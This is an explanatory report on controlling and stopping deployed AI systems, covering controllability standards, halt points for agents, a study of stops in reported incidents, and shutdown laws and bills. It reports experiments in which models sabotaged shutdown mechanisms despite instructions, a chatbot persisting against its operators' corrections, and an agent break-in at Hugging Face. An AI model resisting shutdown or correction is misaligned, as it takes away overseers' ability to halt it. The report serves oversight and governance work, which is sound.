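# Enforcing Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI in Real Operating Conditions

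## What it means to control a running AI system and enforce a standard on it

Enforcing a standard on an AI system means making a requirement binding through checks, orders, penalties or loss of permission to operate. Before release, enforcement relies largely on tests and documents, and the developer can hold the system back until these are complete. A system in use is harder to govern because it meets operating conditions (users, data, surroundings and connected systems) that no test fully reproduced. When something goes wrong, somebody has to notice, have the authority to intervene, and do so before the damage spreads.

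Controllability is an engineering property: the degree to which a person or another system can observe an AI system's state, change its behaviour, take over from it or stop it. Intervention capacity is the combination of detection, authority, technical means and time needed to change or stop a system in use. A company can have an off switch that works perfectly but no intervention capacity, because nobody watches the system at night or because the person watching must wake a director for approval before acting.

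### "Safe, secure and trustworthy"

Two official texts brought the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI into common use. One is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its first principle was that AI "must be safe and secure", which it explained mainly in terms of standardised tests before use and performance monitoring after deployment. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the notes to the US Code in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* show. A further order, published in the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January, required officials to review the policies and regulations that agencies had adopted under Biden's order.

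The other text is the UN General Assembly resolution *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. The United States proposed it, China and 122 other countries co-sponsored it, and it is not binding, as DW reported in *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024). The draft explained "safe, secure and trustworthy" with a longer list of adjectives (human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive and so on) and excluded military systems. One paragraph calls on states to "refrain from or cease the use of" systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. It does not specify who decides which systems those are, and it sets no consequence for continuing to use them.

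For definitions, the usual reference is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in January 2023. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

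In this scheme, safety and security are two parts of trustworthiness. A safe system does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. A secure system has protections that preserve confidentiality, integrity and availability against unauthorised access and use, and a resilient one withstands unexpected events and changes in its surroundings. The phrase "under defined conditions" matters in practice because someone defined those conditions before release, and the system may encounter others in use.

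### From a value to an enforced standard

Nobody can enforce a standard that consists only of an adjective, such as "robust". NIST places robustness under "valid and reliable", and the term means that a system maintains its performance in a variety of circumstances. Suppose a railway company uses a camera system to find cracks in its track, and the law requires the system to be robust.

Someone must first turn the word into a measurable requirement. Here it might be that the system finds at least 95% of cracks longer than five centimetres on dry track in daylight, and at least 92% in rain, in snow glare or with a dirty lens. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 AI scientists and officials, calls this a specification. It distinguishes verification, which is checking whether the system meets the specification, from validation,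 which is checking whether the specification and the finished system meet the needs of users or society. If four-centimetre cracks derail trains, a camera could pass every test and still fail validation, because the specification only covers cracks longer than five centimetres.

The company then tests the system on 400 known cracks in each condition. In daylight, the system finds 380 of them, or 95%. The sampling error is about two percentage points either way, so the true rate could be somewhat below the required rate. The test also covers only the kinds of weather its designers thought of.

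The check in operation is weaker still, because nobody knows in advance where the cracks are. Suppose inspectors walk random stretches each month, find 20 cracks themselves, and look up whether the camera had flagged them. A system that still catches 95% of cracks will miss one of the 20 on average. If three or more misses in a month raise the alarm, that system will cause a false alarm about once a year. A system that has declined to 85% will raise the alarm in only about 60% of months, so the decline takes nearly two months to detect on average. The company can shorten that delay by paying for more inspectors.

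After the alarm, a regulator needs the legal power to order the railway to fix the camera or go back to inspecting the affected lines on foot until it works. The railway must also be able to comply. If it dismissed its inspectors when it bought the cameras, it cannot resume foot inspections, even under a lawful order. Finally, the regulator needs a penalty, either a fine or the loss of approval, large enough that ignoring the order costs the railway more than obeying it.

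A standard can fail if any of these steps is missing, and the step from finding a problem to ordering a correction seems weak at the companies that build the most capable models. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, reconstructed the control structure of a generic AI developer from published safety frameworks, risk reports and regulation. These documents covered access controls, sandboxes and monitoring in fairly close detail. They also described an authority to pause or restrict a system, but didn't identify who holds it, and they identified someone who may widen a deployment but no one who may narrow it. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that the companies may well have such people without disclosing it, but an outsider cannot check.

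### The parts of controllability

*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024), a voluntary technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, breaks controllability into parts that engineers can design and test. A controllable system must represent its state to a controller, meaning an authorised person or another external agent, and it must accept and execute the controller's instructions, so that its state changes.

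An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools. The states of an agent that pays a company's suppliers, for example, might be reading invoices, waiting for approval, paying, and halted. State observability means that a clerk can tell which state the agent is in, through logs or other technical means. The specification recommends that each state last long enough for someone to test it, and that a defined set of operations lead into it. A change from one state to another, such as from paying to halted, is a state transition, and a command from the clerk can trigger it. The place where the command goes in, such as a switch or a software function, is a control point.

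Control transfer differs from issuing a command because it moves the control points themselves from one controller to another. One party releases them and the other takes them over. If the clerk starts paying invoices by hand before the agent has given up access to the bank account, some suppliers get paid twice. If the agent gives up access before the clerk is ready to take over, invoices go unpaid. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) makes the same distinction for ordinary users of agents, separating interruption, which pauses or stops the activity, from takeover, in which the user does the work directly.

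TS 8200 accounts for the time, energy and materials that a transfer of control uses, and for its side effects on the surroundings. Transfer also creates uncertainty. The clerk may not know which invoices the agent had half finished, and the agent's software may not register that the clerk is now in charge. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar on human oversight, treats situational awareness as the condition for a safe handover, and includes the errors people introduce by intervening among the risks that oversight has to reduce. An organisation can verify controllability by testing it, and until someone has tried a stop, the organisation can't be sure it will work. ISO/IEC provide for testing whether the controls function, for testing their other qualities, and for validation after the fact.

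TS 8200 also defines two system states more strictly than their names suggest. A safe state is one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control, and every uncertain state counts as unsafe. If it is unclear whether an agent is still paying people, the agent is in an unsafe state, even if it later turns out to have been idle. A system is "out of control" when it cannot listen for or carry out instructions, and a broken network connection alone can cause this.

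Requiring a system to accept instructions raises a problem specific to AI, because a capable model may work against them. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law has handled stopping dangerous machines, reviews the experiments. In one set of more than 100,000 trials, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly instructed to allow shutdown. Those situations were contrived, and in a benchmark of realistic, benign ones, the rate of resistance to shutdown was about 16%. The rate in real deployments is unknown. These results are still reason enough to put the stop mechanism outside the model's control, which the design of agents makes possible. A model only produces text. A separate, conventional program turns that text into actions such as making a payment or deleting a file, and revoking that program's passwords removes its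 power to do so, whatever the model writes. TS 8200 similarly treats a controllable AI system as two systems, one that performs the AI functions and one that controls the first.

### Oversight is not control

Laws and company policies often promise "human oversight", which can be mistaken for control but may be much less. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reviewed the literature on management, control engineering and AI to distinguish the two. They describe control as an operational activity that takes place before or during operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either happens afterwards or is part of policy and governance, and it works by detecting failures, repairing them and giving people reasons to avoid future ones. By this distinction, a hard limit on what the software may do is control, while accident reports and appeals against automated decisions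 are oversight.

Oversight can therefore prevent harm only by triggering a control. An alert from an anomaly detector, for example, helps only if the engineer who receives it has a way to intervene. Control also depends on oversight. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) treats review as a precondition for continuous human control, since people must be able to examine a system to steer it.

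One objection is that the boundary between oversight and control depends on how one describes the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory line with a human inspector at the end, which can be described as an automated process under oversight or as a single process with a control inside it. They answer that managers should pick one description and document how it is supposed to work. That seems right, but under either description one still has to ask what the person can see, what they can change, and how fast. Manheim and Homewood are sceptical of putting people in an automated process to approve decisions that the design has already fixed, which gives the process "a veneer of human oversight".

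Perez goes further and regards oversight as the wrong place to start. People defer to machines that are wrong, override machines that are right, and lose concentration when they wait hours for an emergency. A person does not have to trigger the stop. Some certified flight-control systems, for example, take command from the crew. But an automatic stop still depends on human judgement, because someone has to decide beforehand when the machine should cut itself off and answer for it when it does so wrongly.

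### Four questions and six places to stop

Perez found no stop in roughly four out of five recorded AI incidents, and argues that any arrangement for stopping a machine has to answer four questions. What can people interrupt, how quickly, and with what side effects? Who may interrupt it, and over whose objection? What evidence justifies interrupting it? Whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence?

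All four questions are easy to answer for the emergency button on an escalator. It cuts the motor, anyone may press it, the evidence is a person in trouble, and a passer-by understands that as well as an engineer. With an AI agent, the evidence, authority and technical means may lie with different people. A clerk may see that payments look odd but have no authority over the software. The manager has the authority but no password. The firm that built the model has the technical means but cannot tell an odd payment from a normal one. A requirement to fit a "stop" button, of the kind in the EU AI Act, answers part of the question about means and none of the other three.

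Even the question of how to control an agent has several answers, because an agent runs on equipment that belongs to different firms. Perez identifies six places where an agent can be halted.

| Where to halt | Who usually controls it | What a halt there leaves going |
|---|---|---|
| The model's generation of output | Model provider | Instructions that the model has already issued |
| The program's access to tools and services | Deployer | Retries, substitute tools, other routes |
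| The server that runs the program | Deployer or cloud operator | Copies that start up elsewhere |
| The servers that run the model | Model provider | The program, with tool calls already sent |
| The processors underneath | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already bought, since export controls reach acquisition and not operation |
| The electricity supply | Utility or data centre | Everything outside the building; the logs may be lost too |

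The list is not exhaustive, since people can also intervene in the channel that multiple agents use to exchange messages. The six are not steps to follow in order. For the invented payments agent, the obvious move is to revoke its access to the bank, which takes seconds and doesn't affect the rest of the company's software. The agent may then try the card account, or email a supplier to promise payment tomorrow. Shutting down the agent's server as well would prevent this, unless a cloud service restarts it automatically, as cloud services often do. The model provider could refuse the agent's requests, but would first have to find out which of its many customers' programs is faulty. Stopping the agent completely requires several parties to act together, in a way they have agreed on beforehand.

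### What a halt leaves behind

None of the six halts reverses what an agent has already done. By the time it is stopped, an agent may have sent messages, placed orders, made payments, added calendar and database entries, or changed records outside its own execution environment. Perez calls these effects the "blind spot" of stopping. Stopping a process prevents its next step, but the results of earlier steps remain in other people's systems. Undoing them requires a new action in those systems by someone who has access and knows what the agent did, and often the consent of whoever received the money or read the email. A supplier can refund a payment, but some effects are permanent, such as someone having read a message.

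Stopping an agent in the middle of a step creates a separate problem. An agent that moves money between two accounts first debits one and then credits the other, and a halt between the two leaves the money missing from both. Software engineers avoid this with atomic operations, which ISO/IEC defines as guaranteed either to happen completely or not to happen. Database systems provide them routinely, but a task that runs across a browser, a mailbox and a bank has no such guarantee. The designer therefore has to choose whether a stop command aborts at once or lets the current step finish. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* lists this choice, along with rollback after a takeover, among the factors that determine whether an interruption control works. Rollback, the return of a system to an earlier version or setting, restores the agent's own software but does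 not reverse changes to bank balances.

### The timing condition

Since a halt acts only on what has not yet happened, an intervention works only if it is fast enough. Written out, the condition is:

*detection time + decision time + execution time < time to irreversible harm*

All four run from the moment the system first goes wrong. Carlucci and colleagues use the same idea in their definition of loss of control, a state in which people can no longer constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI system's changes within the time needed to prevent serious harm. One of the failures they analyze is a correct command to shut down an agent that arrives after the harmful output. They trace it to two kinds of delay, neither of which involves a broken part. The signal can reach the controller late, or the decision procedure can take too long once the signal is there. In their model of a developer, monitoring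 takes place after an agent's session has ended, so a warning about a piece of code may come when the code is already in the product.

In an invented example, the payments agent begins to pay the wrong accounts at 40 payments a minute. Detection takes 2 minutes, the manager takes 5 to decide, and the cut-off takes half a minute, so 300 wrong payments go out in 7.5 minutes. If the bank had limited the agent to 2 payments a minute from the start, 15 would have gone out in the same 7.5 minutes.

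Whether the company meets the condition depends on what it counts as irreversible. Suppose it can absorb at most 120 lost payments. At 40 a minute, it reaches that point after 3 minutes, and the team is 4.5 minutes too late. The limit extends the deadline to an hour, which even a slow manager can meet. The company could also let the alarm cut off access automatically. That would remove the 5 minutes of decision and hold the loss to 100 payments, but it would also halt the payroll whenever the alarm is wrong. Or the company could have the bank hold every payment for half an hour, so that all 300 are still recoverable when the manager answers the phone.

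The limit slows legitimate work, since a company with 500 invoices a day would need more than four hours to pay them at 2 a minute. Its benefit is also a little less certain than the arithmetic suggests, because the figure of 15 assumes that detection still takes 2 minutes. If the alarm goes off only at the 80th wrong payment, a slower agent takes 40 minutes to trigger it, and 91 payments go out by the time the cut-off takes effect. That is far fewer than 300 but about six times as many as 15. A rate limit therefore works best with a detector that can recognise a problem from only a few errors.

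Decision time deserves more attention than it gets, because people hesitate before they act. Perez describes an accident at Davis station, near Boston, in February 2026, when an escalator caught a man's clothing. A marked stop button was within reach, but riders passed for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents prove little, but the equipment was the same both times. Pilots are professionals with an explicit rule to follow, yet they break off only about 3% of the unstable landing approaches that the rule requires them to abandon.

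### When stopping does harm

Stopping a system can do more harm than the fault that prompted the stop. An emergency stop on an escalator can throw riders off their feet, and for years Washington's transit authority kept its stop buttons inconspicuous for fear of pranksters. In a chemical plant, the running process controls heat and pressure, so cutting the power can cause the explosion the operator wanted to avoid. Machinery standards therefore distinguish between a stop that cuts power immediately and one that brings the machine to rest under control before cutting power.

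With AI systems, the more common danger of a shutdown is probably losing the work the system was doing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. Perez imagines an agent that runs a country's energy allocation and diverts power from the country's desalination plants. Halting the agent is the right decision, but the water still does not come back for days. The longer an organisation has relied on a system, the fewer people it has left who can do the work by hand, so stopping a successful system tends to be more disruptive.

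People can also misuse the ability to stop a system. In one documented case that Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed a display name to match the owner's. An organisation that makes its systems easy to stop therefore has to check who is giving the order, and the check must be fast enough not to use up the time the stop was meant to save.

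A plan for stopping therefore needs a safe state to stop in. For the payments agent, that might mean that no transfer is half complete, the queue is frozen, the agent's bank access is revoked, the logs are on a separate machine, and a named person has the list of wages and medical bills that must go out today. It also matters which of the six sites is halted, because cutting the power can destroy the logs that would show which payments were wrong.

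The plan also needs conditions for restarting, which are better agreed before an incident, when nobody is losing money. Perez proposes that an emergency order from a public authority state its reasons, expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that it is necessary, and specify both what must be true before operation resumes and who may certify it. The expiry date protects the company from a stop that outlasts the danger, and the conditions keep pressure to clear the backlog from causing a restart that puts others at risk. For the payments agent, the conditions could be that the engineers can reproduce the fault and show that the repaired version no longer has it, and that the accounts department has traced all 300 payments. The agent could then restart at 2 payments a minute, with somebody outside the team that runs it deciding when to raise the limit.

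## How often harmful AI systems are stopped, and what the law provides

To measure how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. A nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, maintains the database, which is modeled on aviation accident registries. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026. Perez set aside 80 to develop coding rules and classified the other 1,400.

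Two language models from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, made the first assessment of each incident. Each model read the incident's summary and up to eight reports about it, without seeing the other's answers. It then judged whether the AI system was central to the harm, what (if anything) had stopped the system, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. The AI was incidental in 187 incidents, which left 1,213.

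Perez fixed the coding rules before the two models started, but added the procedure for settling the models' disagreements later. Perez registered that procedure publicly after both models had finished and after reviewing their disagreements in a preview of 200 incidents, but before applying it to the full set. Registering everything at the start would have been stronger evidence that the rules were not tuned to the data.

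### What stopped the systems

In 972 of the 1,213 incidents (80%), nothing stopped the system. It kept running, or the harm continued to its end. An apology, an internal review, a later patch or a lawsuit did not count as a stop.

In 76 of the other 241 incidents, the largest group, a private party stopped the system, usually the company responsible. In 2016, for example, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day after it began posting racist messages. Government agencies ordered 58 stops, including the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after flight-control software contributed to two crashes. Courts ordered 41, including a halt to facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. Platforms and cloud providers cut off 34 systems. Only 32 stops (13%) came from a technical mechanism built into the system, which is what people usually mean by a "kill switch".

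It is hard to apply the definition of a "stop" consistently. In 2016 a security robot ran into a small child in a California shopping mall and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but the incident counts as having no stop because the harm was already complete. Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018 counts as a stop, even though the pedestrian its car had hit was already dead.

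### Missing authority and missing technology

Perez classified the 972 incidents without a stop by what had been lacking. In 340, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but absent, so someone would first have had to create a legal power or build a piece of technology. Perez classed no incident as impossible to stop, but this almost follows from the definition, since "possible" includes stops that would have needed technology nobody had yet invented.

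Legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of the 632 cases, and technology was missing in 126. COMPAS, a program that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending, is an example of missing authority. American courts used its scores for years in bail and sentencing decisions. In 2016, journalists documented a racial skew in the scores, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the program's use, with cautions. Turning the program off would have been easy, but no institution had the job of reviewing and suspending it. A fatal Tesla crash in 2016 is an example of missing technology. The car's cameras did not distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky, and stopping the system in real time would have required hazard detection that did not exist.

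The overall ratio of four to one hides a reversal, which appears when the 632 incidents are divided by type of harm or by the system's autonomy:

| Group | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Non-agentic systems | 467 | 71 | 87% |
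| Systems assisting a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 | 14% |

"Agentic" here covers anything that pursues an objective over several steps with limited supervision, including self-driving cars and patrolling robots. Of the 30 agentic incidents where technology was missing, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots, and only 6 involved software agents that do tasks such as paying invoices or writing code. Physical harm is also a mixed category, with chatbots accounting for 18 of its 51 technical gaps. Most of those 18 cases involved self-harm or bad medical advice, and the missing technology was presumably a way to recognise the danger in time.

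Agentic systems were nevertheless stopped most often, in 32% of incidents, compared with 23% for systems that assist a human decision and 18% for non-agentic systems. When Perez held the type of harm constant, the odds of a stop were about three times as high for agentic systems as for non-agentic ones. The data do not show why. One plausible reason is that many agentic systems already needed a permit to operate, so a regulator was watching them and could withdraw the permit.

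In the incident catalogue, Perez found only two systems that resisted being stopped: a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and the chatbot Grok, which in 2025 kept raising the same political topic in unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. This is weak reassurance about current agents, because half the incidents date from 2024 or earlier and the version of the catalogue Perez used predates the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

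### How far the numbers hold

Claude and Codex gave the same answer in 91% of incidents on whether AI was central, in 80% on what stopped the system and in 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Some of that agreement is luck. When most incidents have no stop, two coders who usually answer "no stop" will often match by accident. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

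Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 for the three questions. On the second question, chance alone would have produced agreement of about 63%, and the models closed a little under half the gap between that and 100%. Kappa tends to be low when one category dominates, but 0.32 on feasibility is low even allowing for that.

Much of the disagreement on feasibility came from cases in which a company could switch off its own system but had no legal duty to do so. Such a case can be coded as a stop that was available but unused, or as one for which the authority was absent. The models split in this way on 273 of the 972 incidents. Where no other rule applied, Perez counted these cases as available but unused. That choice works against the argument that authority is missing, so the figure of 632 is more likely too low than too high.

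The models could agree and still be wrong. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which they had agreed and changed the coding of five. The 80% figure is more reliable than those changes might suggest. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically throughout, 82.6% had no stop, and settling the contested cases the other way would raise the overall figure to about 86%.

The claim that authority is usually what's missing is more fragile because it depends on how harm from deepfakes is classified. Perez's coding rules class harm from AI-generated content on platforms as a legal gap, on the ground that the main thing lacking is a duty to remove the content and a remedy that works across borders. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, enacted in May 2025, gives this classification some support. It requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request,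 so a law can supply at least part of the remedy. But deleting a video does not stop the system that made it, and Perez acknowledges in the rules that platforms cannot reliably screen such content in advance, which is a technical gap.

Perez tested the convention by reversing the 78 cases in which it had settled a disagreement between the models. Counting those cases as technical lowers the share of gaps due to missing authority from 80% to 68%. But the convention affected far more than 78 cases, since both models cited it in their reasons for 249 of the 506 legal gaps. Leaving out those 249 lowers the share to 67%, while counting them all as technical lowers it to 41% and makes missing technology the more common problem. The opposite pattern for physical harms and agentic systems depends far less on the deepfake rule, since most of those cases fall under other headings. But Perez did not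 register that breakdown in advance, and the models were least consistent in judging autonomy and type of harm.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) provides some independent evidence that the technology exists for services that a company hosts. It rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on models in use, and found that major providers already run the underlying technology for fifteen of them. The ratings assume a cooperative company, and none of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable state that operates the system itself.

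No coding rule can correct the reporting bias, because the database contains failures that became public. If an engineer notices a fault and turns the system off before anyone gets hurt, usually nobody writes about it. If operators had quietly stopped another 1,000 harmful systems, the share without a stop would be 972 of 2,213, or 44%. The bias probably affects built-in technical stops most, because a mechanism that works within a second leaves nothing to report, so the true share of such stops could be well above 13%.

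The 80% figure therefore describes publicly reported harm well, but it is a poor estimate of how often people stop faulty AI systems in general. The finding is still serious because, in these cases, earlier safeguards had failed and someone needed to step in.

### Forty instruments, seven binding stops

Perez then surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI to see which provide for stopping an AI system. Seven contain a binding requirement: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese regulations, two South Korean acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. A requirement counted if it empowered an authority to order a stop, obliged a company to stop a system, or obliged a company to build in the ability to stop it.

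The figure of seven out of forty understates how common binding stops are. Thirteen of the forty instruments are American state laws on companion chatbots with much the same content, and another twelve are international texts, technical standards or company policies, most of which are not binding. Excluding those twelve and counting the chatbot laws as one leaves sixteen national and regional instruments, seven of which have a binding stop.

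The bigger limitation is that only three of the seven laws provide for stopping a system in operation: the EU AI Act, one of the Korean acts and the Vietnamese law. The EU act gives its stop button to private overseers, not to a public authority. The other four laws provide for suspending a service, blocking content or ending a customer's right to use a system. California's act, for instance, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has disabled the system's labelling of AI-generated content, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

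The remaining 33 instruments mostly rely on disclosure or promises. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report critical safety incidents, without giving anyone the authority to interrupt the model. The chatbot laws require operators to refer suicidal users to crisis services, but none requires them to end the conversation. In their safety frameworks, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI promise to delay or withhold development or deployment in certain conditions, but the frameworks have no provision for halting a model already in use.

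Perez left out laws that govern existing activities in which AI is now used, and those laws contain some of the strongest powers to stop a system. California's motor vehicle department suspended Pony.ai's driverless testing permit in 2021 under vehicle rules, and regulators grounded the 737 MAX under aviation law. Consumer protection law can be used against a model directly. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' photographs without proper consent. A 2024 court order barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. Both companies had to confirm in a sworn statement that they had made the deletions required of them, but an outsider cannot easily check this because a model's parameters are quick to copy.

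In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed the public arrangements of 24 countries as of August 2026. They found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for each of deployment control and incident reporting. Even those arrangements may not work in practice. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), who compared the policies of seven countries and the EU in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, caution that a documented commitment does not prove compliance.

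### South Korea, Vietnam and China

South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has provided for an "emergency shutdown" since 2020. The head of any central government agency may request that a developer, provider or user activate it when this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. This is one of the few triggers anywhere that does not depend on the company's own judgement of the risk. However, the science minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so an agency could lawfully request a shutdown from a company that has no means of carrying it out. The act also does not put any one agency in charge, and Perez doubts that the arrangement could cope with a real emergency.

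The country's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, did not fix this. The minister can order a company to stop or correct a breach of its safety duties only after an investigation, and a company that disobeys the order can be fined. The act mentions the emergency shutdown once, in a clause that funds research into how to implement it.

Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibilities most clearly. After a serious incident, the developer and provider must promptly fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help with the repair. If necessary, the state agency can require a suspension or recall without first waiting for the company to fail to act. Systems already in use when the law took effect have a year to comply, or eighteen months in healthcare, education and finance. During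 that period, the authority can still request that a system be suspended or shut down if it finds a risk of serious harm.

China's rules for stopping AI systems grew out of its control of online information. Under the Interim Measures of 2023, a provider of generative AI that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, and correct the fault, for example by further training. Regulators normally issue warnings, public criticism and an order to make corrections before they suspend the whole service, but they can suspend it without these steps if the circumstances are serious.

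China's rules on human-like companion services, in force since July 2026, go a little further. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit the service's functions or stop providing it, and must keep the relevant records. China is the only one of these jurisdictions to address preserving evidence when a system is stopped. If a provider refuses to make corrections, regulators can order it to stop the service, with fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) where harm to life or health results. For a large technology company, losing the service would matter far more than the fine.

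These provisions are current as of early October 2026. None of the forty instruments specifies who may authorise a system's return to service, or on what evidence.

### SB 1047 and the AI Kill Switch Act

American lawmakers have tried to legislate specifically for shutting down the most capable AI models. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it on 29 September. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", covering the training run, the model itself and every derivative under their control. They would also have had to state in advance when they would use a shutdown, and to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. The requirement would not have covered copies on other people's computers, which developers cannot shut down.

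The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would require companies to be able to stop their AI systems and would let the government order them to do so. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules requiring companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use, or shut the system down. After a covered incident, the department could order such measures in proportion to the danger. The company would have to preserve the model's parameters and operating data, which neither SB 1047 nor any other American proposal in Perez's survey would have required.

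*Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a bill that would apply only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If an operator offers the system to others, the bill would apply only if the operator also earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. The penalty for defying an emergency order would be up to $20 million a day, so a company at the revenue threshold could lose a year's revenue from the system in 25 days.

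The main argument for the bill is that the United States currently has to improvise when it needs to stop an AI system. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) points out that no law requires developers to keep a working way to intervene, and that in June 2026 the Commerce Department had to use an export rule to take two Anthropic models offline. A statute could settle in advance who may give such an order and on what grounds, which would protect companies as well as the public. Supporters also argue that customers will trust agents with more valuable work if someone can reliably stop them.

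Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, thinks the debate misunderstands the technology. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that Gates told NBC that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and make themselves impossible to shut down. Gates would rather see mandatory monitoring. His objection has some force against the duty to build a switch, since a company can generally turn off a model on its own servers. It is a much weaker argument against the power to order a halt, because a company that is able to stop may not want to, and monitoring alone would not change that.

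The bill might not have covered the break-in that prompted it. A covered incident must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, the definition includes a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. If deaths or damage trigger the order, it comes after the irreversible harm it should have prevented. A report on the fifteenth day may also come too late for the department to do anything useful.

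Ansari argues that the computing used in training is a poor guide to what a model can do, because developers can add capability later by letting the model reason for longer or connecting it to tools. A model below the bill's cost threshold could therefore be as dangerous as one the bill covers. Perez's objection is that the bill's measures for halting a system do not reach the servers that run an agent's program, the processors or the power supply, and that the bill does not set the order in which to apply the measures. The bill would, however, require the department to weigh the risk that a stop poses to critical infrastructure, and to consider requiring companies to be able to move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version.

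Congress has also considered intervening earlier. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators had drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Blocking a release avoids the disruption of withdrawing a system people already depend on, but it cannot address faults that appear only in use.

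None of these proposals had become law by late November 2026. The Senate blocked a separate shutdown bill by Republican John Kennedy in September, and the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass the act before the session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. If it doesn't pass by then, he can reintroduce it in the next Congress, when he will be in the House leadership and Democrats will control both chambers. However, President Trump said before the midterms that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority.

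## Robotaxis: permits, recalls and unforeseen road conditions

Nothing stopped the system in about 80% of the incidents that Perez counted, but robotaxis, or driverless taxis, should be among the easiest AI systems to stop. In California, a company needs a permit to run them, and the state can suspend that permit. The company also usually owns every car and can send new instructions to all of them at once. The records of two companies, Cruise (then controlled by General Motors) and Waymo (owned by Google's parent, Alphabet), show how much these advantages help when the cars encounter something on the road that the engineers did not plan for.

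### The limits on a driverless car

A self-driving car's operational design domain is the set of roads, areas, speeds and weather for which the company designed it. Waymo's cars are "Level 4" on the industry's scale. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) explains that a Level 4 car does all the driving without human intervention, but only inside its domain, and must manage its own failures and stop safely.

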